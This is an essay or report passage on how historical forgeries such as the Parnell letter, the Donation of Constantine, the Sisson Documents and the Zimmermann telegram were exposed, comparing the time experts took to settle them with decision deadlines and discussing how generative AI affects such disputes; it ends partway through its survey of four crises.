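# Authenticity disputes in crises: how forgeries were settled in the past, and what generative AI changes

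## Authenticity, deadlines and the question AI raises

An authenticity dispute is a disagreement over whether a document, recording or data record really comes from the person, time and place attributed to it. On 18 April 1887 *The Times* of London printed a letter excusing a political murder in Dublin and bearing the signature of Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the Irish party in the British Parliament. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, Parnell told the House of Commons at ten past one that night that the letter was "a villainous and barefaced forgery", and the House then voted 370 to 269 to advance a bill on crime in Ireland. The forger, Richard Pigott, confessed in February 1889, twenty-two months after the vote.

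The letter probably did not decide that vote. Fifty-one members would have had to change sides to stop the bill, and *The Times* had predicted a great majority in the same issue. But the paper did time the letter for the vote. According to Hansard for February 1890, its manager admitted as a witness that he had chosen to publish it on the day of the bill's second reading. A case like this therefore raises the questions of how long it took to learn the truth and whether knowing it sooner would have changed what anyone did.

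### Authentic, true, unaltered

A document is authentic if its stated maker made it at the stated time and place. It is true if what it says is correct. A document can be either one without the other.

The archival scholar Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, describes how a forgery can contain true information. Fires and invasions destroyed many medieval charters, which were their owners' only proof of the rights granted in them. Some owners therefore wrote replacements with the same contents and counterfeited the signatures and seals. Such a replacement is a forgery, but everything in it about the owner's rights may be correct. Her opposite example is a birth certificate that the proper office issued in the proper form but with the wrong date of birth, so it is authentic but false. The date in her example is an accident, but the certificate would be just as authentic if a clerk had entered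 the wrong date deliberately. Moss and Thomas, in *Authenticating and Evaluating Evidence*, extend the point to whole archives, which can pass every test of authenticity and still be full of half-truths.

This matters in a crisis because people tend to assume that settling whether a document is authentic also settles whether its claims are true. Exposing a forgery does not refute the claim inside it. Pigott's confession cleared Parnell of writing the letter, yet the judges who investigated the affair still upheld some of the lesser charges against members of his party. Similarly, a leaked order can be authentic even if nobody carried it out, or if its author wrote it to deceive whoever might intercept it.

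Usage varies a little between fields. Duranti calls a document "genuine" when it is what it purports to be, and "authentic" when it has all the required formal elements, such as the right signature. Archivists who work with electronic records add the condition that nobody has tampered with the record. InterPARES, an international research project on such records, includes both conditions in its definition of *authenticity*. *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* separates them more usefully into identity (did the stated person write this?) and integrity (has anyone altered it since, and did the alteration change its essential character?).

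Evidence that a digital file is unaltered does little to show that it is authentic. Investigators who collect a file usually compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a small part of the file. A matching hash a year later is good evidence that the file is the one they collected. But as Dashti (2026) points out in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, it cannot show that the file was authentic when it was created. If someone uploads a wholly invented video and nobody changes the file afterwards, its hash will still match.

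Provenance, the record of where an item came from and who has held it, would help with that earlier stretch. For a video that might come before the International Criminal Court, Dashti's subject, this record covers who filmed it, where it first appeared, how investigators downloaded it, whether the original still exists, and who has had access since. Forgers have long known how to abuse provenance. Duranti writes that in the ancient world a document got its authenticity from where it was kept, such as a temple or a public archive, so people began to deposit forgeries there.

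### Deadlines and settlement times

Whether an investigation can help the person who has to act depends on the decision deadline and the settlement time. The decision deadline is when that person must act, whether or not anyone has answered the authenticity question. The settlement time is how long it takes, from the item's appearance, for informed people on different sides to accept a verdict on it. In Parnell's case, the deadline fell less than a day after the letter appeared, while settlement took about twenty-two months.

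The phrase "on different sides" matters because agreement within one side does not settle a dispute. Parnell knew at once that he had not written the letter, and his friends presumably believed him, but the dispute continued until the forger confessed and the newspaper and Parnell's political opponents stopped claiming the letter was genuine.

Deadlines vary widely. A court can often adjourn, but a government facing reports of an incoming attack may have only minutes to judge whether they are authentic. In that case, the question of authenticity affects crisis stability (the degree to which neither side has reason to strike first out of fear that the other will). Whoever releases a document can also reduce the time available to check it by holding it back until the deadline is close, as *The Times* did. Even a timely verdict may be ignored. Inspectors exposed the forged papers about uranium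 from Niger before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the invasion went ahead.

### What "undecidable" can mean

People who call an authenticity dispute undecidable may mean one of three things. The mildest is that nobody can settle it before the deadline. Parnell's letter was undecidable in that sense on the night of the vote, though the means of settling it already existed.

A stronger meaning is that nobody will ever settle the dispute, because the evidence is gone. The Casket Letters are an example. They are eight letters and some sonnets that Mary, Queen of Scots, supposedly sent to the Earl of Bothwell in early 1567, around the time her husband, Lord Darnley, was murdered, and they seem to implicate her in the killing. Her opponents, who claimed to have found them in a silver box in June 1567, showed them to English commissioners in December 1568. The commissioners compared the handwriting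 with letters Mary had sent to Elizabeth I and accepted the papers as Mary's, but refused to let her representatives see them. Elizabeth wanted neither to accuse Mary of murder nor to acquit her, and the inquiry gave her the result she wanted by finding nothing proven.

The originals later went back to Scotland, where Mary's son, James VI, probably destroyed them in 1584. Only copies survive, most of them translations. The copies kept by the family of Elizabeth's minister William Cecil have no signatures or dates. Historians therefore cannot compare the handwriting or examine the ink and paper, and for most of the letters they cannot study the French that Mary would have used. Scholars have argued for more than four hundred years over whether the letters are authentic, forged, or a mixture of the two.

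In 1568, the originals lay on a table next to known samples of Mary's writing. If both sides had been free to examine them, they might well have reached a verdict, or at least left later scholars a better record. A dispute that misses its deadline can still be settled later, but it can become impossible to settle if nobody preserves the evidence.

In the strongest sense, a dispute is undecidable if nobody could settle it even with all the evidence. Real examples are hard to find. A letter can be checked against where the sender was on the day it was dated, what the sender knew at the time, the paper and ink, the messenger, and any reply from the recipient. To make the dispute undecidable in principle, a forger would have to match all of this evidence, including details the forger had never heard of.

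### What a test result is worth

Most evidence about a disputed item proves nothing by itself. It shifts the odds, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the shift:

odds of forgery after the evidence = odds of forgery before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is a forgery than if it is authentic. In symbols, with F for forged, A for authentic and E for the evidence:

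P(F|E) / P(A|E) = [P(F) / P(A)] × [P(E|F) / P(E|A)]

Suppose that authentic items outnumber forgeries 9 to 1, and that a test flags 90% of forgeries but also 10% of authentic items. Most people would describe this test as 90% accurate, but a flagged item has only a 50% probability of being a forgery. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are forgeries and the test flags 90 of them; the other 900 are authentic and the test flags 90 of those as well. The same result follows from the odds. Before the test, the odds of forgery are 1 to 9. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 10%, or 9, and multiplying the odds by 9 makes them 1 to 1.

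As forgeries become more common, a flag from the same test becomes more reliable, but a pass becomes less reliable. If forgeries are as common as authentic items, the odds that an item is a forgery start at 1 to 1. A flag raises them to 9 to 1, so a flagged item has a 90% chance of being a forgery. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. When forgeries were rare, an item that passed had odds of 1 to 81, about a 1% chance of being a forgery. When half of all items are forgeries, that chance is 10%.

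The starting odds are usually the hardest number to justify. Forgeries may be much more common among damaging letters that turn up on the morning of a vote than among documents in general.

Parnell's speech contained both weak and strong evidence. His denial had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an innocent man and a guilty one would both have denied writing the letter. His remarks on the signature could have been much stronger evidence. He told the House that only two letters in the signature resembled his own, and that many members had seen his real signature and could compare the two. Anyone with a sample of his real signature could have tested that claim, but the House voted immediately after he spoke.

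Several pieces of evidence together can shift the odds a lot, since their likelihood ratios multiply. A second flag with a ratio of 9 would raise the 50% probability above to 90%, but only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Two tests that look for the same flaw will mostly be wrong about the same items, so running both adds little. This is why it helps to have an independent channel, a second source of information that the forger does not control, such as the supposed sender's own files.

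The same arithmetic helps distinguish three meanings of "undecidable." On the night of the Parnell vote, evidence with a likelihood ratio far from 1 existed, but nobody had yet presented it. For the Casket Letters, such evidence once existed but no longer does. A dispute is undecidable in principle only if all the evidence that could ever bear on it has a combined ratio close to 1.

### What generative AI adds

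Generative AI is software that produces new text, sound, images or video, usually from a short typed instruction, after training on very large collections of existing examples. Language models can produce letters, memos and messages in the style of a particular ministry or person. Voice models can generate speech from any given sentence in the voice of someone whose recordings the user supplies. Image models can make pictures of events that never happened. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) includes an image of an American president shaking hands with Iran's supreme leader, generated from a one-line instruction. Video models can do the same with moving pictures, and related tools can put one person's face on another's body in existing footage. A realistic fake of a real person or event, made or altered with AI, is usually called a deepfake.

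Forgery is much older than generative AI, but Ferrara argues that it has become cheaper. A convincing fake recording used to take a skilled editor or voice actor, and now a forger can produce many versions and keep the one that looks right. Ferrara adds that many institutions came to rely on certain kinds of proof because they were expensive to fabricate. A video of a general giving an order was once strong evidence that the general gave it, because hardly anyone could have faked it. As more people become able to fake such a video, the video alone becomes weaker evidence under Bayes' rule, because its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

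How far AI makes authenticity disputes undecidable depends on which claim about AI is meant. The most common claim is that fakes now arrive faster than anyone can check them. Ferrara describes newsrooms that must authenticate material on tighter timelines while a flood of plausible content uses up their attention. This claim is only about deadlines. The worry about the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, is largely about deadlines too, since a false objection can use up time even when it persuades nobody.

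Another claim is that digital evidence no longer comes with a record of its history. Dashti notes that messaging apps remove the data showing when and how a file was made, that platforms delete footage before investigators can save it, and that repeated reposting obscures the original. The Casket Letters posed the same problem on a smaller scale. The missing information matters more once a realistic picture is no longer convincing by itself, though AI did not create the problem.

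Ferrara warns of disagreement that is "epistemically irresolvable", because each side can point to believable synthetic documents for its own version of events. This argument better supports a more modest conclusion, that checking will take more effort and people who distrust each other's documents will take longer to accept a verdict. It does not show that real and fake will soon be impossible in principle to tell apart, though Ferrara's wording comes close to claiming this. Even if a file's sounds and pixels revealed nothing, investigators could still check evidence outside the file. Dashti's list for a war-crimes video includes the original source, the location, weather data, satellite images and witness testimony, and a forger would have to fabricate or control all of these. Ferrara's own remedies include better records of origin, which would be pointless if no evidence could separate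 the authentic from the forged.

The central question is therefore whether cheap generative AI delays the settling of disputes past the deadlines that matter, or makes some disputes impossible to settle. The answer matters in practice only where a timely verdict would have changed the decision. In Parnell's case it may not have, because his opponents had a majority of 101.

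## How philology and diplomatics expose a forgery

Long before laboratories could test ink, scholars settled authenticity disputes mostly through philology and diplomatics. Philology is the study of texts and their language, and it can date a text by its words and style. Diplomatics, named after *diploma*, an old word for an official document, is the study of such documents by their form, including script, seals, formulas and dating. In both disciplines, scholars compare a doubtful item with genuine writing from its supposed period.

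### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

In the decree now called the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337, gives Pope Sylvester I his palace, his crown, the city of Rome and all the provinces of Italy and the West. He also announces he will move his seat of government to the East. Someone, probably in the pope's writing office, forged the decree in the eighth century. At least ten popes cited it in disputes over their power, as Christopher Coleman notes in his introduction to the treatise that did most to discredit it.

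Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, wrote that treatise in 1440. Coleman published it in English as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). It reads like a prosecutor's speech and often insults the forger ("numskull, blockhead"), but it also makes a series of separate arguments, some much stronger than others.

Valla begins by asking an imagined audience of kings whether any of them, in Constantine's place, would have given away Rome and half an empire out of generosity. He then writes a speech in which Sylvester refuses the gift, because a pope who governed provinces would have to collect taxes, wage wars and shed blood. He also argues that Constantine had no legal right to give the West away and that Sylvester had no right to take it. These arguments are probably the weakest part of his case. They lower the initial odds that the decree is authentic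 but can't do much more, because rulers sometimes do surprising things and an emperor can sign a decree that he has no right to sign.

Valla next argues that the gift left no trace. If the popes had taken over the West, someone must have replaced Constantine's governors with the pope's, and someone must later have thrown those out. Valla demands to know who did it, when, and where it started. He points out that historians had recorded the commanders of Athens and Thebes, yet nobody had recorded any of this. He also cites the historian Eutropius, who served in the army of Constantine's nephew Julian and described a later peace with Persia as the first time Rome had ever given up part of its territory. Eutropius could hardly have written that if Constantine had already given up half of it. Finally, Valla owned many coins that Constantine and later emperors had struck with Latin inscriptions,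 but neither he nor anyone he knew of had seen a coin from a pope who ruled the West.

Missing records are good evidence against an event only when the event would have left traces. A missing deed to a single farm would prove very little, but a transfer of half the Roman Empire should have left thousands of traces, so finding none is far more probable if the transfer never happened.

Valla also checked where the text came from. Readers of his day knew the Donation mainly through the *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law by the monk Gratian, where a heading credited it to an older life of Sylvester. According to Valla, the oldest copies of the *Decretum* lacked the passage. The life of Sylvester, a common book read aloud in cathedrals every year on the saint's day, contained no such grant.

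Valla then examined the decree's language. In it, Constantine acts together with his "satraps", a title for Persian governors. "Whoever heard of satraps being mentioned in the councils of the Romans?" Valla asked. The emperor gives the pope a *phrygium*, meaning a tall white cap, but Valla knew of no such noun in Latin. The military gifts include *banna*, apparently banners, but Valla could not find out what the word meant. The clergy receive *udones*, or felt socks, which the forger explains as white linen. Valla could remember the word only from the poet Martial, who used it for socks made of goat hair. The grammar is also wrong for the period. Where a Roman would have written *decernimus ut utantur* ("we decree that they use"), the forger wrote *decernimus quod uti debeant*, a construction that Valla associated with the uneducated people of his own time.

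Some of the mistakes are about time. The decree lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, but in a later clause Constantine is still planning to build a city in his own name. He also describes having placed the finished document over the body of Saint Peter while he was still writing it. The date at the end names Constantine and Gallicanus as consuls, the officials after whom Romans named each year. Coleman confirms that they did not hold office together in the year the date implies.

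### What Valla got wrong

Anachronisms are much stronger evidence of forgery than implausible motives, because an emperor can act foolishly but can't use a word that doesn't exist yet. However, an odd word may have come from a copyist, since medieval copyists sometimes changed the wording and nobody in 1440 had the original decree to compare.

Boba (1990) makes this objection forcefully in *The Donatio Constantini and Valla's Oratio Confronted*, arguing that Valla worked from a late and corrupt copy. For example, Valla mocks a phrase about the people "subject to the Roman church", but in the oldest manuscripts the people are subject to Constantine's own rule. Boba also points out that Constantinople had its name by 330, within Constantine's lifetime. He concludes that the oldest version is a mostly plausible grant of religious honours, and that scholars have repeated Valla's verdict for five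 centuries without checking it.

Boba is right about several of Valla's arguments, but that does not make the document genuine. The oldest text, as Boba quotes it, still contains the satraps, and the later case against the Donation did not depend on Valla's copy. In 1889 and 1890 the German historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst compared the full text with other documents and found many expressions typical of the papal writing office in the 750s and 760s. Romans of that time used "satrap" for high officials. The strange *banna* turned out to be a copying error for *banda*, an eighth-century word for flags. Valla also thought the forger wrote *seu* ("or") for "and" out of ignorance, but this was ordinary eighth-century usage. Valla could tell that the Latin was not Constantine's, but he had little interest in finding out who wrote it.

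Valla exposed the Donation but accepted another forgery that helped his case. To show that Constantine gave the Church only modest gifts, he quotes a letter attributed to Pope Melchiades, Sylvester's predecessor. Coleman's note calls that letter "as palpable a forgery as the Donation of Constantine itself".

### Other critics, and the king who employed Valla

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, rejected the Donation about seven years before Valla, after finding no support for it in the older histories. Reginald Pecock, an English bishop, also rejected it in the mid-fifteenth century. *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (Levine, 1973) finds no reason to think that Pecock had read Valla. Pecock was trained in logic and had little interest in Latin style. He compared the story with church histories, some of which were unreliable.

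Of the three verdicts, Pecock's seems to have been independent of Valla's. Cusa also owed nothing to Valla, but Valla had read Cusa and was impressed, according to *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* (Renna, 2014). Cusa's and Valla's verdicts were therefore not fully independent, though Valla's arguments about vocabulary went well beyond anything in Cusa.

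Valla had a political reason to write. He was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting for the kingdom of Naples against the wishes of Pope Eugenius IV. Camporeale, in *Lorenzo Valla's Oratio on the Pseudo-Donation of Constantine*, explains that papal claims to decide who ruled Naples rested on the Donation, and that Valla wrote in support of Alfonso. In a 1443 letter to a cardinal, Valla denied writing out of hatred for the pope and said he had written for truth, religion and a certain fame. Renna thinks Valla also hoped to draw the German emperor into Italy's troubles.

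A motive like this is a reason to check a critic's work, but not to dismiss it. Anyone with a good library could check whether Roman decrees mentioned satraps without trusting Valla. The motive matters more in judging what he left out, and it may explain why he was so easy on the letter from Melchiades.

Valla's treatise did not end the dispute. The German knight Ulrich von Hutten first published it in print in 1517, and Martin Luther and other Protestants then used it against Rome. The Catholic scholar Agostino Steuco defended the Donation in a book against Valla in 1547. Around the end of the century Cardinal Cesare Baronius, the leading Catholic historian of the period, conceded that it was not authentic, though Levine cites evidence of debate as late as 1621. Informed people on both sides thus took about a century and a half after Valla's treatise to agree, more than eight hundred years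 after the decree appeared in the eighth century.

### From Papebroch's doubts to Mabillon's tests

Valla had attacked a single text, but diplomatics began with a dispute over whole archives. Daniel Papebroch, a Jesuit in Antwerp who edited the lives of saints, had to decide which old documents to trust. In 1675 he published an essay arguing that many of the oldest charters (formal grants of land or rights) in monasteries were forgeries, including those of the great French abbey of Saint-Denis. The charters were the monasteries' title deeds, so the essay angered the Benedictine order, to which Saint-Denis belonged.

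Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk in Paris, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He could examine many early originals in his order's archives, a great advantage over Papebroch, who had handled few. He described what authentic charters of each period looked like, rather than just defending the charters one by one. He also printed engraved samples of handwriting from authentic charters so that others could compare charters against them.

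An examiner first checks the material a document is written on. Frankish kings issued charters on papyrus until the later seventh century and then changed to parchment, while the popes kept using papyrus into the eleventh century. A parchment document presented as a papal original from the year 800 is therefore suspicious.

Script can also show that a document is later than its date. The clerks of the early Frankish kings wrote a cramped, looping hand, and a clear, rounded script spread only under Charlemagne, around 800. If a charter dated 650 is in the later script, it can't be the original. It may still be an honest copy, so the script alone doesn't prove forgery.

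The formulas are the set phrases with which an office opened and closed its documents and named its ruler. Charlemagne used the title of king until the pope crowned him emperor on Christmas Day 800, after which his clerks changed it. A charter dated 790 that calls him emperor is therefore clearly suspect. Early Frankish clerks dated documents by the year of the king's reign, so a date counted from the birth of Christ would be out of place. The examiner also checks whether the king could have been at the stated place that day and whether the witnesses were alive.

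The way seals were attached also changed. Early Frankish kings had their wax seal pressed onto the face of the sheet, and seals hanging from a strip or cord became usual for kings only centuries later. An authentic seal doesn't prove that a charter is authentic, because forgers sometimes cut a seal from an old charter and attached it to a new one. For signatures, the examiner needs to know who made each part. Charlemagne's clerks drew most of his monogram and he probably added only a small stroke in the middle, so a flowing signature of his whole name would be suspicious.

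All of these checks depend on comparison with undoubted originals, since an examiner has to see some of an office's charters to know how it wrote them. Mabillon insisted that the examiner should judge from all the features together. One odd feature may be a clerk's slip, but several unrelated ones are hard to explain that way.

Papebroch wrote to Mabillon that he was convinced, which is rare in disputes about authenticity. He had been right to suspect that forgery was common, but he had lacked a reliable way to tell which charters were forged. In his 2001 edition of the charters of the Merovingians, the first Frankish royal dynasty, the German historian Theo Kölzer judged roughly two thirds of the nearly two hundred texts to be forgeries.

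Later scholars improved the tests. In the 1750s and 1760s two French Benedictines, Toustain and Tassin, extended Mabillon's work in six volumes that covered many more countries and periods. In the 1860s Theodor Sickel, in Vienna, learned to recognise the individual clerks of a royal office by their handwriting and favourite phrases. He could then check whether a known clerk had written a doubtful charter, rather than judge whether it looked old enough. A decade later Julius Ficker, in Innsbruck, showed that some charters with contradictory dates were authentic. A king might make a grant in one town in March, and a clerk might write it up in another town in June and mix the two dates. Such contradictions were fairly common in authentic charters, so their likelihood ratio was much closer to 1 than scholars had assumed when they treated them as strong signs of forgery.

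### The Sisson Documents

The same tests work on modern papers if someone applies them properly. In early 1918 Edgar Sisson, a former magazine editor, was in Petrograd for the Committee on Public Information, the American government's wartime propaganda agency. He bought a set of documents and photographs of others from a Russian journalist, Evgeni Semenov. They seemed to prove that Lenin, Trotsky and the other Bolsheviks who had seized power in November 1917 were taking orders and money from Germany. The agency gave the documents to newspapers that autumn, then published nearly seventy of them in a pamphlet, *The German-Bolshevik Conspiracy* (1918). Its introduction describes the Bolshevik government as "not a Russian government at all".

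The pamphlet includes a report by two scholars on whether the papers were authentic, which the agency requested on 18 October 1918 and had by 26 October. One, the historian J. Franklin Jameson, knew no Russian, so the judgement fell mainly to Samuel Harper, a professor of Russian at the University of Chicago. According to EBSCO's *George F. Kennan Proves Russian Sisson Documents Are Fakes*, the two scholars saw "no reason to doubt the genuineness or authenticity" of 53 of the 68 documents. Harper admitted in his memoirs that for patriotic and political reasons he had let the government use him.

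George Kennan, an American diplomat and historian, took up the case again in *The Sisson Documents* (1956). Like Valla, he began by asking what else would have to be true if the documents were genuine. The German General Staff would have had to keep two secret offices in Petrograd, on enemy territory, without anyone else hearing of them. The peace talks between Germany and the Bolsheviks at Brest-Litovsk would have had to be a sham. The Allies had captured the German Foreign Office's files on those talks, and Kennan found no sign in them that any German involved knew of such an arrangement. When the talks broke down and Germany prepared to attack again, it withdrew its official missions from Petrograd for their safety, but the documents describe the secret offices carrying on peacefully through the fighting.

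Kennan then tested individual claims. Eighteen of the letters are signed by a Colonel R. Bauer, whom Allied officials could never find in the German army lists. When they complained, Semenov explained that the name was a cover for one Bayermeister. A German intelligence officer named Bauermeister did exist, but he was serving in the Carpathians in the summer of 1917, when he was supposed to have been meeting Bolsheviks near Petrograd. His memoirs from the 1930s suggest that he had heard of only one document of this kind. Kennan thought the real author of eighteen secret letters would very probably have noticed, after sixteen years, that the American government had published them.

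Kennan also examined the form of the papers, much as Mabillon would have. The German letterheads contained mistakes, letters attributed to German officers were in perfect Russian, and the dates did not follow the practice of Soviet offices, which gave two dates while Russia was changing its calendar. The encyclopedia article *Sisson Documents* adds that papers supposedly from different offices had come from the same typewriter. Kennan agreed with an earlier handwriting study that pointed to Anton Ossendowski, a journalist who worked with Semenov, and concluded that Ossendowski was the leading forger.

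Some of this evidence was unavailable to the first panel. In 1918 the German files were still in Berlin, and Bauermeister had not written his memoirs. The panel's handling of the typewriter and the dates is harder to excuse, because that evidence was on papers already in American hands. The panel could have compared the typing on documents from supposedly different offices. It either did not do so or missed the match. It had about a week, in wartime, to answer a government that had already published the documents.

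A German pamphlet of 1919 had already denied that many of the officers existed and pointed out the faulty letterheads. The denial alone proved as little as Parnell's, but anyone with authentic German military stationery could have checked the letterheads.

As in Parnell's case, exposing the forgery did not disprove every charge. Other German records show that Germany did send the Bolsheviks money in 1917, though that is very different from running their government.

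### A forger's typewriter and an out-of-date form

During the Cold War, forgery became a routine problem for intelligence services. *Psywar by Forgery*, a study Fryxell wrote for the CIA that was long kept secret, counts 32 cases of forged or invented documents from the Soviet bloc between 1957 and the middle of 1959. The most dangerous may have been a letter that East Germany's foreign intelligence service mailed to a senior French official in July 1957. It bore the name of Elim O'Shaughnessy, head of the political division at the American embassy in Bonn, and recommended that Washington support German ultranationalists.

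The forgers had prepared for the O'Shaughnessy letter. In May a parcel bomb had killed the wife of the police chief in Strasbourg, and French officials had been receiving hate letters from a German nationalist group that the East Germans had invented. Fryxell judged the letter good enough to have done real damage to relations between France and the United States. The typewriter exposed the forgery, because the East Germans had used the same machine for other propaganda.

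In another case the forgers got the form wrong. In July 1958 a Cairo newspaper printed a secret State Department circular, supposedly from Assistant Secretary William Rountree, about a plan to break up the union of Egypt and Syria. Its secrecy marking had gone out of use in 1953, and the department had replaced the printed form in 1955. The department had sent the real circular with that number nine months earlier. Messages of this kind carried the name of the Secretary or Acting Secretary of State, never an Assistant Secretary's. A communist radio station on the forgers' own side had also described the circular on 9 April, eight days before the date on it.

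Fryxell worked for one of the parties to these disputes, so her account warrants some caution. But most of the errors she lists are specific enough that someone with access to the department's files could confirm them.

### What the methods need

In each of these cases the critics needed comparison documents, and often one side held nearly all of them. The State Department could check the Rountree circular against its own files, but a reader in Cairo had to take the department's word. The comparison documents must also be authentic, as Valla's trust in Melchiades shows.

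Access to the original matters almost as much. Valla had only a bad copy and spent some of his effort attacking a copyist. President Wilson blocked the State Department's attempts to investigate the Sisson papers in 1920 and 1921. The originals then disappeared until 1952, when they turned up in a White House safe. Kennan would have had difficulty examining the typing and handwriting without them.

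The forger must also have made a mistake. If the East Germans had bought a new typewriter for the O'Shaughnessy letter, that particular test would have found nothing. Exposed forgeries are the ones whose forgers made mistakes, so they don't show that all forgers do, and nobody knows how many undetected forgeries are still in the archives.

The last requirement is time, though analysis takes up little of it. Renna thinks Valla wrote most of his treatise in April and May 1440. Mabillon took six years to answer Papebroch, but he was founding a discipline. The long delays occurred because nobody with the right skills had looked, the originals were in a safe, or the losing side was not ready to give up. A faster method of analysis would do little to shorten the last two kinds of delay.

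### Forgers and critics learn from each other

Anthony Grafton, a historian of scholarship at Princeton, argued in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that forgery and criticism have developed together since antiquity. A good forger has to anticipate what sceptical readers will check. When a critic exposes a forgery and publishes the method, the next forger can read it. Some people were both forgers and critics. Annius of Viterbo, an Italian friar, published invented ancient histories in 1498 along with rules for deciding which historians to trust, and Grafton shows that later scholars borrowed from them. Erasmus, one of the best textual critics of the sixteenth century, probably wrote a treatise on martyrdom that he published as the work of an early Christian bishop.

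If Grafton is right, no test stays reliable forever, because forgers can learn from every published test. But critics have had an advantage, because a forger has to finish the document at some point, while critics can keep re-examining it with methods that did not exist when it was forged. The eighth-century clerk who wrote "satraps" could not have guessed that someone would one day catalogue the vocabulary of his own office. Grafton observes that forgers tend to give themselves away like this, by writing the assumptions of their own time into the past. However, this advantage only helps critics who can wait, and someone who has to decide by a deadline often can't.

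A digital file has no paper, ink or handwriting, so tests of material and script mostly don't apply. Investigators can still examine the file's format, traces of the software that made it, and the typeface of any text. In 2017 Pakistani investigators doubted a document dated February 2006, which the prime minister's daughter had submitted, because its typeface, Calibri, did not come into general use until 2007. The defence replied that test versions had been available earlier. A font looks the same from any computer, so it can't identify the machine that was used, as a typewriter's worn letters could.

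Seals and signatures are weaker evidence when they are only images, because anyone can copy an image perfectly. Digital signatures replace them and rely on mathematics instead of appearance. The idea of an original also changes, because two copies of a file can be identical. To find the earliest one, an investigator has to check the records of whoever sent, stored or received it.

Tests of wording, formulas and dates still apply to messages today, almost unchanged. A forged message can contain the wrong title, an abolished form number or a meeting that never took place, and AI can now help examiners check for such errors against reference material. But a forger with the same material can remove many of them before anyone sees the message.

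Valla's second argument, the search for outside traces, carries over best because it does not depend on the document's appearance. He asked who had replaced the emperor's governors. An investigator examining a leaked recording of a general ordering an attack can likewise ask which unit received the order, who acknowledged it, and whether any troops moved.

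## Four crises: when the decision was taken and when the document was settled

In 1917, 1924, 2002 and 2017, a disputed document came to light before a war, an election or a blockade. The dates of these crises are recorded well enough to compare how long experts took to settle whether the document was authentic with how long others took to act. Three of the documents were forgeries. The 1917 document, a German telegram, was genuine, though many Americans refused to believe it.

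### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent coded instructions to his envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to let its submarines attack all ships around Britain, including neutral ones, and Zimmermann thought this might bring the United States into the First World War. If it did, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and German support for reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

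Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cables in 1914, so the Germans sent the message through the Americans. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, includes a translation of the later German inquiry into the leak. According to the inquiry, German officials gave the coded text to the American ambassador in Berlin and told him it concerned the Allies' reply to President Wilson. The State Department delivered it to the German embassy in Washington on 19 January. The embassy put the part meant for Mexico into an older code and telegraphed it onward.

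British naval codebreakers, known as Room 40 after their office in the Admiralty, intercepted the message and could read most of it. They had good reasons not to hand it straight to the Americans. Germany would change its codes if it learned about Room 40, Washington would learn that Britain was reading American diplomatic traffic, and gaps in the decoded text would make it easier to doubt. William Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, solved these problems by obtaining another copy through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. This copy was in the older code, which the British had largely worked out, so they could fill the gaps. It also carried the date and heading that the Washington embassy had added, so the Germans would suspect a leak in Mexico.

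The trick worked, and on 4 April 1917 the German investigators reported that a traitor was to blame. They thought codebreakers could hardly have produced a text without gaps, especially in a name like Arizona, which took four code groups to spell. They also noted that the Washington embassy had kept its codebooks in a cabinet whose combination nobody had changed since 1902.

The British held the telegram back for more than two weeks, hoping that the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. Wilson broke off relations with Germany on 3 February but did not ask for war. On 22 or 23 February (accounts differ) the British showed the text to Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, who cabled it to Washington on the 24th. In that cable, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, Page repeated the British story that the copies came from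 Mexico and passed on the more useful hint that the State Department could probably get the coded text from the cable office in Washington.

American newspapers published the telegram on 1 March. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (History of Government, 2017), by Foreign Office historians, says that some people took it for Allied propaganda. Stefan Rinke thinks a majority of Americans did (*Zimmermann Telegram*, 1914-1918-online, 2014). Their suspicion was reasonable, because Britain badly wanted the United States in the war and would have been as eager to pass on a good forgery as an authentic telegram.

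The Senate demanded an answer the same day, and Wilson vouched for the telegram. The Morning Oregonian (1917) put his assurance in its front-page headline on 2 March and reported below it that the government was withholding the details. Secretary of State Robert Lansing then cabled London, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, that members of Congress were trying to discredit the telegram because it came from one of the countries at war. He had no doubts himself, but he wanted someone from the American embassy to decode the copy the department had obtained from the Washington telegraph office. The department could then say it had the text from "our own people".

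Edward Bell of the embassy decoded the telegram with an Admiralty official on 2 March. His pages of numbers and German words survive as DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet for the Zimmermann Telegram* (1917).

This check was partly independent of the British. Britain had no hand in making the telegraph company's copy, which showed that the German embassy had sent those numbers to Mexico. But reading the numbers still depended on a British codebook. The Americans asked for a copy of the code, and Page reported on 2 March that there were "serious difficulties". He had heard that the Germans never used the code without complicated variations, which only one or two experts in London understood. The German inquiry found, however, that the embassy had used the code for this telegram with no extra key.

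Bell's worksheet suggests that the British would have found it very hard to invent a codebook that turned a harmless message into this one. The number 67893 appears three times and means "Mexico" each time. The numbers 13605, 13850 and 13918 stand for *Februar* (February), *finanziell* (financial) and *folgend* (following), which are in alphabetical order, as one would expect in parts of a real codebook. A forger would have had to take well over a hundred numbers they could not change and give them meanings that kept such patterns and made sense as German.

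The public never had to weigh any of this, because Zimmermann admitted on 3 March that the telegram was his. According to the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram*, he confirmed it again in a speech to the German parliament on 29 March. If he had denied it, the American government could not have published the codebook without exposing Room 40. Sceptics would have had only Wilson's word, and the dispute might have lasted until the archives opened. It was settled in two days mostly by luck.

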